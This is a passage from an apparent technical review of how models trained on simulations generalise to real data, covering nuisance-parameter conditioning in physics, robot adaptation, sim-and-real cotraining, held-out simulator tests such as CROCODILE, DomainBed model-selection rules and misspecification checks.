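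The score rewards narrow intervals but penalises wrong coverage:

$$\text{score} = -\ln\big[(w + 0.01)\, f(c)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is the share that contain the true value. The penalty $f$ is 1 if $c$ is within two standard errors of 68.27%. Outside that range it rises steeply, and more steeply when the intervals are too narrow than when they are too wide, because physicists consider understating uncertainty the worse mistake.

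| Entry | Public leaderboard | Final score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.878 | −0.582 | Joint first |
| Ibrahime | 0.823 | −0.576 | Joint first |
| HZUME | 0.179 | −2.16 | Third |

Higher scores are better. The final evaluation used 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments each, while the leaderboard used 10 trials. The tolerance for wrong coverage shrinks as the number of experiments grows, which probably explains much of the drop in scores. Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* that resampling the results could not reliably separate the top two entries.

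The HEPHY team, from Vienna, used the method closest to the one described above, but without histograms. One network estimates the probability that an event comes from each of four processes. Other networks learn how the density of each process changes with the three nuisances that distort energies and momenta, and simple factors account for the other three. Multiplying and adding these pieces gives the likelihood of the data for any combination of $\mu$ and the six nuisances. The team then profiled this likelihood. The expected interval for $\mu$ was 20% narrower than in a traditional binned analysis.

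Ibrahim Elsharkawy's entry, Ibrahime, used both conditioning and some robustness. It trained networks to learn the density of one class while avoiding regions typical of the other. Their scores changed relatively little when the nuisances shifted. A classifier then combined these scores with the original features, and a fit estimated $\mu$ along with the energy scales of jets and taus. The third entry used decision trees to predict the nuisance values from the averages and variances of the features, and passed the predictions to the model that estimates $\mu$.

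All three leading entries therefore estimated nuisances from the data. The tie for first place doesn't show that full conditioning is better than starting from robust features. Benato and colleagues note that the two winners' results were not strongly correlated, which suggests that combining them could do better. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that participants could train with the same program that shifted the test data, so the challenge covered "known unknowns" but no unexpected biases.

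### Robots that infer the physical conditions

A walking robot can't collect thousands of events before each step, but it can compare the movements it commanded in the last half second with the movements that followed. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this comparison in Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots that trains entirely in simulation.

1. Train a walking policy that receives the true conditions: the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the terrain. An encoder compresses these 17 numbers into eight, and the policy and encoder learn together.
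2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions. During this step the robot walks using the module's own imperfect predictions, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking.
3. On the real robot, let the module update its estimate ten times a second while the policy chooses actions a hundred times a second.

In simulated tests, with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the success rates were as follows.

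| What the policy knows about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (domain randomisation) | 62.4% |
| An estimate of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| An estimate of the eight compressed values (RMA) | 73.5% |
| The true conditions | 76.2% |

RMA recovered most of the advantage of knowing the conditions. Domain randomisation produced a more cautious policy that had to work under all conditions. Estimating the physical values themselves did worst of the four, partly because different combinations of conditions can affect the robot in the same way, which makes them impossible to distinguish from its movements. Kumar and colleagues argue that the estimate doesn't have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action.

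This may explain why the real robot coped with ground that the simulator couldn't produce. It walked on sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure, although it had not trained on sinking ground or vegetation. It also got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts. Perhaps sand affects the legs much as some combination of friction, load and weak motors would, and if so, the module can respond to it without a separate entry for sand. Kumar and colleagues still say that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet.

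*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the general idea behind such methods. A single model assumes that all examples share the same parameters $\theta$. A context-adaptive model makes the parameters a function of the context, $\theta = f(c)$, like the threshold of $50c$ in the detector example. The context can be a measured quantity, a patient's history or, for a large language model, the examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues point out that when groups differ, a single model can fail badly by fitting an average case that doesn't exist or learning a trend that is reversed within every group. As in the two-world example, recovering the true relationship then requires information about what distinguishes the groups.

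### Training on simulated and real demonstrations together

Another way to keep the information is to train on simulated and real data together and let the network distinguish between them. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that uses camera images to push a T-shaped block to a target position. A person steered the arm to produce the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. The *mixing ratio* is the probability that a training example is real.

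With 10 real demonstrations, a policy trained on those alone succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, while one trained on the best mixture of real and simulated data succeeded in 14. With 50, the best mixture raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in all 20. The scores for the best mixtures are slightly inflated because Wei and colleagues picked them from several ratios, each tested in only 20 attempts, but with 10 or 50 demonstrations every ratio improved on real data alone. Adding simulated data helped up to a point, after which only more real data improved performance.

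The successful policies had not learned to ignore the difference between simulation and reality. A simple classifier could tell whether an observation came from simulation or reality every time from the representation of the observations, and 74% to 93% of the time from the last layer of the network.

To find out why, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, which let them control the differences and run 200 attempts per policy. Making the two simulators' images look the same helped when their physics matched. When the physics differed, it lowered the success rate, and adding a label for the simulator restored it. The same image can require different pushes under different physics, so a policy that can't tell the simulators apart has to compromise between them. Matching the physics improved performance by 15.5%, so accurate contact forces may matter more than realistic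 images for this kind of task.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that alignment is most useful when the representations of related simulated and real situations are close together but still distinguishable. If the representations are far apart, the policy learns nothing from the simulation that it can use in reality. If they coincide, it mixes up the actions suited to simulation with those suited to reality.

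Their experiments covered three tasks (assembling a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away), with 50 demonstrations from the target and about 3,000 simulated ones. Pooling these without reweighting gives a mixing ratio of 0.016, and in tests between two simulators the best ratios were between 0.016 and 0.3. Closer alignment generally went with higher success, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, but the correlation could be negative when only the physics differed. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy having difficulty telling the simulators apart. However, a small network could identify the source almost perfectly in every case, so the information was present and the policy may have failed to use it.

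A real-robot experiment compared ordinary joint training with methods that add alignment, a source label, or both. The combined method attaches the label to the representation and uses an adversary to align the rest. Each method had 30 attempts per task at each of three ratios (0.016, 0.1 and 0.3). The second column averages over the tasks using the best ratio for each, and the third averages over all three ratios.

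| Training | Success, best ratio per task | Success, all three ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | – |
| Joint training | 51% | 39% |
| With alignment by optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
| With alignment by an adversary | 48% | 38% |
| With a source label | 51% | 40% |
| With a label and an adversary | 62% | 52% |
| The same, with the label's influence halved | 70% | 54% |

Neither alignment nor the label helped much alone, but the two together did, and their lead doesn't depend on picking the best ratio afterwards. The paper's text gives about 74% for the method in the last row, a higher figure than its counts support. That method averages two predictions, one made with the label and one without. Wei and colleagues had tried the opposite, exaggerating the label's influence, and found no benefit over ordinary joint training.

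A source label, like any group label, covers even differences that nobody has named. But the network can learn what the label implies only from real examples with correct answers. Robot demonstrations provide such examples, while real jets don't come with correct answers. The label also stays the same if someone later replaces the table with a more slippery one.

### When the estimate absorbs an unlisted nuisance

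Conditioning works only if somebody can name the nuisance or the model can infer it. An unlisted nuisance can also distort the estimate of a listed one. In the detector example, the analyst infers $c=1.1$ whenever the average measured energy is 55 GeV. Two unlisted changes could produce the same average while the true calibration is still 1.

Suppose the electronics add 5 GeV to every reading. The classes then centre on 45 and 65 GeV, and the average is 55. The inferred calibration is wrong, but the resulting threshold of 55 GeV is right, a fortunate case like that of the robot on sand.

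Suppose instead that 75% of the events are signal. The classes still centre on 40 and 60 GeV, but the average is again 55 GeV, so the analyst again moves the threshold there. It now rejects 16% of the signal, and the overall error rate is 12%. Leaving the threshold at 50 GeV would have kept the error rate at 2.3%. Even with a million events, the calibration would still be wrong by 10%, although the analyst would quote it to within 0.02%.

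A separate calibration measurement could expose the mistake. If it gave $1.00 \pm 0.02$, the fitted value would be five standard deviations away. Fitting the whole distribution instead of the average would also help here, because the two peaks are not where a calibration of 1.1 would put them. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether the data seem to determine the nuisance more tightly than they should. But none of these checks works if the unlisted nuisance affects the data in nearly the same way as the listed one. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because neither the 2021 comparison nor the challenge included an unlisted nuisance.

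### When to condition and when to remove

Conditioning on the nuisance is the better choice if the right answer depends on it, a simulator can reproduce its effects over a realistic range, and the data seen in use are enough to estimate it. The friction under a walking robot meets all three conditions, and so does a detector's energy scale when thousands of events share it.

Removing a factor makes more sense when it should never affect the answer, as with the colour of a table, because estimating it would only add complexity. Removal can also be the only option if the model has to make a prediction from a single example and the nuisance can't be inferred from that example.

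Ghosh and colleagues add the case of an analysis that only counts events above a threshold. Suppose an experiment expects 200 signal events on top of 10,000 background events. The background fluctuates by about 100, so the signal has a significance of 2 standard deviations. A cut on one more feature keeps 80% of the signal and 25% of the background, which raises the significance to $160/50 = 3.2$. But if the number of background events that pass the cut is uncertain by 5%, or 125 events, the total uncertainty is about 135 and the significance falls to 1.2, so the analysis does better without the feature unless it can measure that background.

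Neither approach suits the difference between Pythia and Herwig. Removing information about the generator hides the uncertainty, as the Sherpa test showed. A classifier that took the generator's name as an input would need a fit to choose between the two programs or interpolate between them, and real jets may not resemble the output of either.

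## Testing on simulators that played no part in training

Real jets have no labels, so researchers can't directly check a tagger on them. Instead, they usually test it on a *held-out simulator*, which they use only for testing, not for training or choosing settings. Ghosh and Nachman used Sherpa this way in their experiment. Cosmologists have since run a more detailed test. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) applied a network trained on IllustrisTNG galaxies, without retraining it, to 201 simulations from an independent code.

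### From IllustrisTNG to CROCODILE

The network estimates the matter density $\Omega_m$ and the clumping of matter $\sigma_8$ from a catalogue of galaxies, and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. It treats the catalogue as a graph that links galaxies less than about 10 million light years apart. Its inputs are the distances and angles between linked galaxies, each galaxy's velocity along the line of sight, and the logarithm of the number of galaxies. Genel and colleagues had trained it on IllustrisTNG simulations in which 35 parameters varied. As Nagamine and colleagues describe it, the training used only one simulation code and no explicit invariance method, such as an adversary or a penalty. The experiment therefore tests ordinary training on many settings of one simulator.

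CROCODILE uses a different code and different subgrid physics. Its developers set the strength of supernova feedback by comparing it with detailed simulations of expanding gas bubbles, instead of tuning it to the properties of whole galaxies. Its black holes also push much less gas out of massive halos. Gas and stars weaken the clustering of matter by up to about 27% on some scales in IllustrisTNG's default model, but by only a few per cent in CROCODILE's. The 201 test simulations vary 26 parameters, five of them cosmological. They have the same volume and resolution as the training simulations, so the network can process them without adaptation.

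The training catalogues included every galaxy with at least 20 star particles. Star particle mass is one of the settings that vary in CROCODILE, so the same rule would have selected different kinds of galaxy in different simulations. Nagamine and colleagues therefore used the equivalent mass as the threshold. A looser threshold changed the errors by at most 5%.

The table gives root-mean-square errors and the average of

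$$\chi^2 = \left(\frac{\text{estimate} - \text{true value}}{\text{stated standard deviation}}\right)^2,$$

which should be about 1 if the stated uncertainties are right.

| Test simulations | Error in $\Omega_m$ | Error in $\sigma_8$ | Mean χ² for $\Omega_m$ | Mean χ² for $\sigma_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | 0.035 | 0.093 | – | – |
| CROCODILE, all 201 | 0.132 | 0.124 | 30 | 25 |
| CROCODILE, the 155 within the training range of galaxy counts | 0.053 | 0.107 | 4.6 | 22 |

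Over all 201 simulations, the network did no better than always guessing the average true value. A mean χ² of 30 corresponds to a typical error of about 5.5 times the network's estimated standard deviation. The mean χ² values for all 201 simulations leave out three extreme simulations for each parameter; with those included, they are 56 and 265. Nagamine and colleagues consider this overconfidence more dangerous than the inaccuracy, because in a real survey nobody knows the true values and nothing in the network's output would reveal the error.

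### How galaxy counts explain the errors

The remaining 46 simulations each contain more than 24,396 galaxies, the maximum in the IllustrisTNG set. The figures in the table imply an error of about 0.26 in $\Omega_m$ for these 46, which account for almost nine tenths of the total squared error. In several of them the true $\Omega_m$ was between 0.35 and 0.5, but the network estimated 0.07 to 0.12, and in one case a negative value.

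A controlled test explains why the network underestimates $\Omega_m$, even though universes with more matter tend to form more galaxies. Nagamine and colleagues changed only the number of star particles that each gas particle produces, which raised the number of galaxies in the same universe from 5,100 to 9,200. The estimate of $\Omega_m$ fell from 0.34 to 0.31, while that of $\sigma_8$ rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a rise of about 2.5 times its stated standard deviation. The network had learned to respond to extra galaxies mainly by raising its estimate of $\sigma_8$ and slightly lowering that of $\Omega_m$. Far outside the training range, the same response drives the estimate of $\Omega_m$ towards zero.

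This probably also explains why the network's estimates of $\sigma_8$ remain overconfident inside the range. Supernova feedback changes the number of galaxies without changing the cosmology, and the network treats much of that change as a change in $\sigma_8$. Even the in-range error of 0.107 is only slightly below the error of about 0.115 that would come from always guessing 0.8 for values spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0.

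Nagamine and colleagues also looked for a direct effect of CROCODILE's unfamiliar physics. Errors in $\Omega_m$ were correlated with the strength of supernova feedback, but the correlation disappeared once they accounted for the number of galaxies. Within the training range, the quarter of simulations with the largest $\Omega_m$ errors did not differ from the rest in any of the 26 parameters. They conclude that the network failed because it had to extrapolate in the number of galaxies, which fits the earlier success of the network trained on ASTRID's wide range of counts. This conclusion is convincing for $\Omega_m$ but less so for $\sigma_8$, because most of the overconfidence in $\sigma_8$ remains even without extrapolation in the count. They tested only one network and one kind of input, without the selection effects of a real survey.

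### What a passed test proves

The network did better on 27 CROCODILE simulations that Nagamine and colleagues ran with default parameters and different random starting conditions. The average bias was only 0.013 for $\Omega_m$ and 0.028 for $\sigma_8$, and the mean χ² values were 1.1 and 1.4 respectively. Anyone who had tested the network only on these simulations would have concluded that it transfers to CROCODILE with well-calibrated uncertainties.

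Suppose, though, that a model passes a thorough test on each of $k$ held-out simulators. Let $p$ be the share of all plausible simulators on which it would fail. If the $k$ simulators are independent random draws from that population, they all pass with probability $(1-p)^k$. The largest $p$ that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

If a method passes its test on every simulator left out of training, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 95% after one simulator, 63% after three and 45% after five. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 simulators. CROCODILE's 201 simulations count as one simulator because they all use the same code.

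Even these bounds are optimistic, because simulators are not independent draws. The codes behind SIMBA and ASTRID both descend from GADGET-3, and CROCODILE's code builds on GADGET-4, its direct successor. IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID also tie the winds from galaxies to properties of the whole galaxy or its halo, and their developers tuned them to similar observations of nearby galaxies. Tuning to the same observations makes codes agree on the quantities people have already checked, even if different errors produce that agreement. If three simulators are so similar that tests on them always give the same result, three passes count as one and the bound is 95% again. CROCODILE's different calibration makes it a better test than another code tuned to the same galaxies.

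The bound also requires nature to be like another draw from the population of simulators. If every simulator lacks some process that occurs in nature, passing any number of these tests doesn't limit the resulting error. Probing the representation for leaked information doesn't help, because a probe can detect only differences between simulators that somebody has run.

Passing such a test doesn't show that the model ignores the spurious feature, either. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyzes this for two yes-or-no features, one stable and one a shortcut. In the main example, the stable feature agrees with the label in 77.5% of cases everywhere, while the shortcut agrees in 90% of the training cases. Li proves that, given enough data, ordinary training with a standard penalty on large weights then produces a classifier that follows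 only the shortcut.

| Where the classifier is used | Follows the shortcut | Follows the stable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90% | 77.5% |
| First held-out group | 85% | 77.5% |
| Second held-out group | 35% | 77.5% |

The same classifier passes on one held-out group and does worse than guessing on the other. It beats the invariant classifier on the first group, so a researcher who compared the two only on that group would choose the wrong one.

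### Claims about sample size

More data from each simulator can't replace a suitable choice of simulators, although some recent theory might seem to promise this. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims that with $E$ training environments, the number of examples needed from each is at least

$$N \ge \frac{a}{\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{b}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated excess error, and $a$ and $b$ depend on such things as the flexibility of the classifier and the required confidence. According to this rule, adding environments reduces the number of examples needed from each, but only down to the minimum $b/\epsilon$.

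One step in the argument wrongly assumes that a single classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no larger than that of classifiers fitted separately to each environment. The single classifier's error can't be smaller, and it may be much larger. If two simulators give opposite labels to the same inputs, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, but the claimed bound on its excess error shrinks towards zero as the samples grow. The argument therefore doesn't prove the rule. A companion paper on small samples, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), also claims too fast a rate of convergence, because its proof rescales the error but not the constant that limits how much one environment can affect it.

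The main limitation would remain even if the proofs were corrected. Both papers' bounds on the error in a new environment include a term for how much that environment differs from the training ones, and Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce this term. For a model trained on simulations and used on real data, the term measures how much the simulators differ from nature.

*Rural Readiness* (2026) studies a harsher setting, in which an adversary chooses the environments, and proves nearly matching lower and upper bounds on the number of samples needed. Such results can bound how much data a learner needs under stated assumptions about the environments, but they can't establish that Pythia, Herwig and nature meet those assumptions.

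### Choosing settings without using the test

A simulator can influence a model without supplying any training data. Most of the methods in the earlier sections have a penalty weight such as $\lambda$. If researchers try several weights and keep the one that works best on Sherpa, they have used Sherpa to choose the model, and it is no longer a held-out simulator. Suppose 20 weights are equally good, and random variation gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 2 points. The weight with the highest measured accuracy will then look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. When the weights differ in quality, choosing on the test simulator also selects a model that suits that simulator in particular.

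*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the selection rule matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their benchmark, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment for testing, trained on the others with 20 random choices of settings, and applied three selection rules to the results. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

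| How to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy on unused data from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| By leaving out each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| By accuracy in the test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

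On Coloured MNIST, IRM's accuracy rose 18 points when its settings were chosen for accuracy on the test environment, although it trained on no images from that environment. Good settings existed, but choosing by accuracy on the training environments didn't find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard selection on the test environment as a valid way to compare methods, and argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

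Leaving out one training environment at a time did worst here, even though it seems closest to testing on an unfamiliar simulator. Coloured MNIST has only two training environments, so each trial model trains on just one, and IRM has no second environment to compare it with. The same would happen with Pythia and Herwig. To choose $\lambda$ properly, a physicist would need at least two generators for training, another for choosing $\lambda$ and a fourth for the final test. Few fields have that many independent simulators. Butter and colleagues, for instance, used Sherpa to choose how to interpolate between Pythia and Herwig, so Sherpa was not fully held out when they tested on it.

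The best-known result of DomainBed is that, under each selection rule, no method beat ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported the same in the published version, with fourteen methods. They suspect that their larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning helped ERM beat earlier published results, and they allow that other methods might improve on ERM with similar care.

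### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods report larger gains. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method. But ERM reached 85.7% on PACS in the 2020 study, which would reduce the best method's lead over ERM from 3.5 points to 1.6. Some of the remaining lead may come from the best method's architecture, a *mixture of experts*, which sends each input to a few of its subnetworks.

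Researchers are still building benchmarks to remove such ambiguities. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) presents one that compares nine methods that combine several kinds of input, using the same architectures, data splits and selection rules for all of them. It attributes the gains reported before DomainBed largely to inconsistent evaluation.

Large pretrained networks make it harder to say what counts as held out. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web training data cover so many kinds of image that they may include the test environments. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the environments in standard benchmarks are not well separated. CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions from the web, does well on them without further training, possibly because it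 trained on similar images. Similarly, Herwig would not count as a held-out test simulator for a jet network pretrained on Herwig data.

### Benchmarks that can't reveal spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't change the spurious correlations enough to harm a model that relies on them, so methods that avoid those correlations have no chance to do better. ERM's strong results may therefore be due to the benchmarks, rather than to spurious features doing little harm in practice.

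Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a test environment can reliably show which models rely on a shortcut. Under those conditions, there should be no strong positive correlation, across many models, between accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy in the test environment. Most current benchmarks have such a correlation, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, which Salaudeen and colleagues treat as a warning sign. In Li's example, the first held-out group fits this pattern, because the shortcut classifier is more accurate both in training and in the test. On the second group, the classifier that did better in training does worse, so only this group shows which classifier relies on the shortcut.

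*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, notes that Coloured MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with an explicit spurious correlation between environment and label. DomainBed's averages over seven datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles the problem IRM was meant to solve. But IRM didn't do well on Coloured MNIST either. All nine methods scored about 52% there when the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the training environments, and less than 43% when they chose settings by leaving out each training environment in turn.

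*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds coherent subsets of images within test sets where accuracy on the line breaks down, even though it holds for each test set as a whole. Accuracy on the line across a whole test set therefore may not mean that a model has no harmful shortcuts. Averages can hide failures in physics too, which is a reason to report results separately for different regions of the data, as the CROCODILE study did for high and low galaxy counts.

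A group with several simulators can run a similar check before trusting a held-out one. It can train many models of varying quality and compare each model's accuracy on the training simulators with its accuracy on the held-out one. If the two accuracies rise together, the held-out simulator may be a fair test of general quality, but high accuracy on it is weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features.

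### Warnings that need no labels

Users of a model on real data can't measure its errors, but they can check whether the inputs look like the training data. The simplest check is whether each known quantity lies within its training range. In the CROCODILE simulations, a limit of 24,396 galaxies rejects 46 of the 201 simulations, including essentially all of the worst failures in $\Omega_m$. Rejecting them lowers the error in $\Omega_m$ from 0.132 to 0.053, but lowers the mean χ² for $\sigma_8$ only from 25 to 22. The 155 accepted simulations therefore include many with badly overconfident estimates, and the check misses changes in feedback that alter the number of galaxies without pushing it out of range.

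A more general check applies to *simulation-based inference*, which uses simulated data to work out which parameter values could have produced an observation, as the CROCODILE network does. A basic test checks whether the simulator is *misspecified*, meaning that it differs structurally from nature.

1. Run the simulator across the full range of its parameters and reduce each result to a few summary numbers.
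2. Compute the same numbers for the real observation.
3. Measure how far the observation lies from the simulated results, allowing for the correlations between the numbers.
4. Find the share of simulations that lie at least as far from the rest. If it is very small, treat the model's estimate as unreliable.

With many real observations, researchers can also compare the two distributions as a whole, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy. Neither version needs the true parameter values.

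Such a test can detect a change only if varying the simulator's own parameters can't reproduce it. As a made-up example, suppose a simulator produces two measurements of a parameter $\theta$, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and $\theta$ varies with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of $\theta$ is close to the average of the two measurements, and its error has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

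| Unlisted fault in the real data | Difference between the measurements | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to the first measurement | Shifts by 3.5 standard deviations | 2.5, or 3.5 stated standard deviations |
| Adds 5 to both measurements | Unchanged | 5, or 7 stated standard deviations |

The test catches the first fault because the two measurements no longer agree. It misses the second, which causes twice the error, because the data look exactly as they would if $\theta$ were larger by 5, and a shift of 5 is well within the normal range of $\theta$. Extra galaxies in CROCODILE had a partly similar effect, since they led the network to predict a higher $\sigma_8$. A test with more summaries, such as galaxy masses, might have distinguished the two causes. Nagamine and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates that respond to such shifts, but their study didn't include any.

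Running the test on the model's own representation may miss the differences that would have given a warning, because invariance training tries to make different simulators look the same there. The representation is a convenient summary because it is already short, but it could look normal even when the classifier makes errors on real data.

Testing the raw inputs avoids this but tends to produce too many warnings. Every simulator differs from nature in some detail, so with enough data a sensitive test will reject all of them, including those whose faults don't affect the answer. How easily one can detect a difference is also a poor guide to how much harm it does, as Jo and colleagues found with EAGLE.
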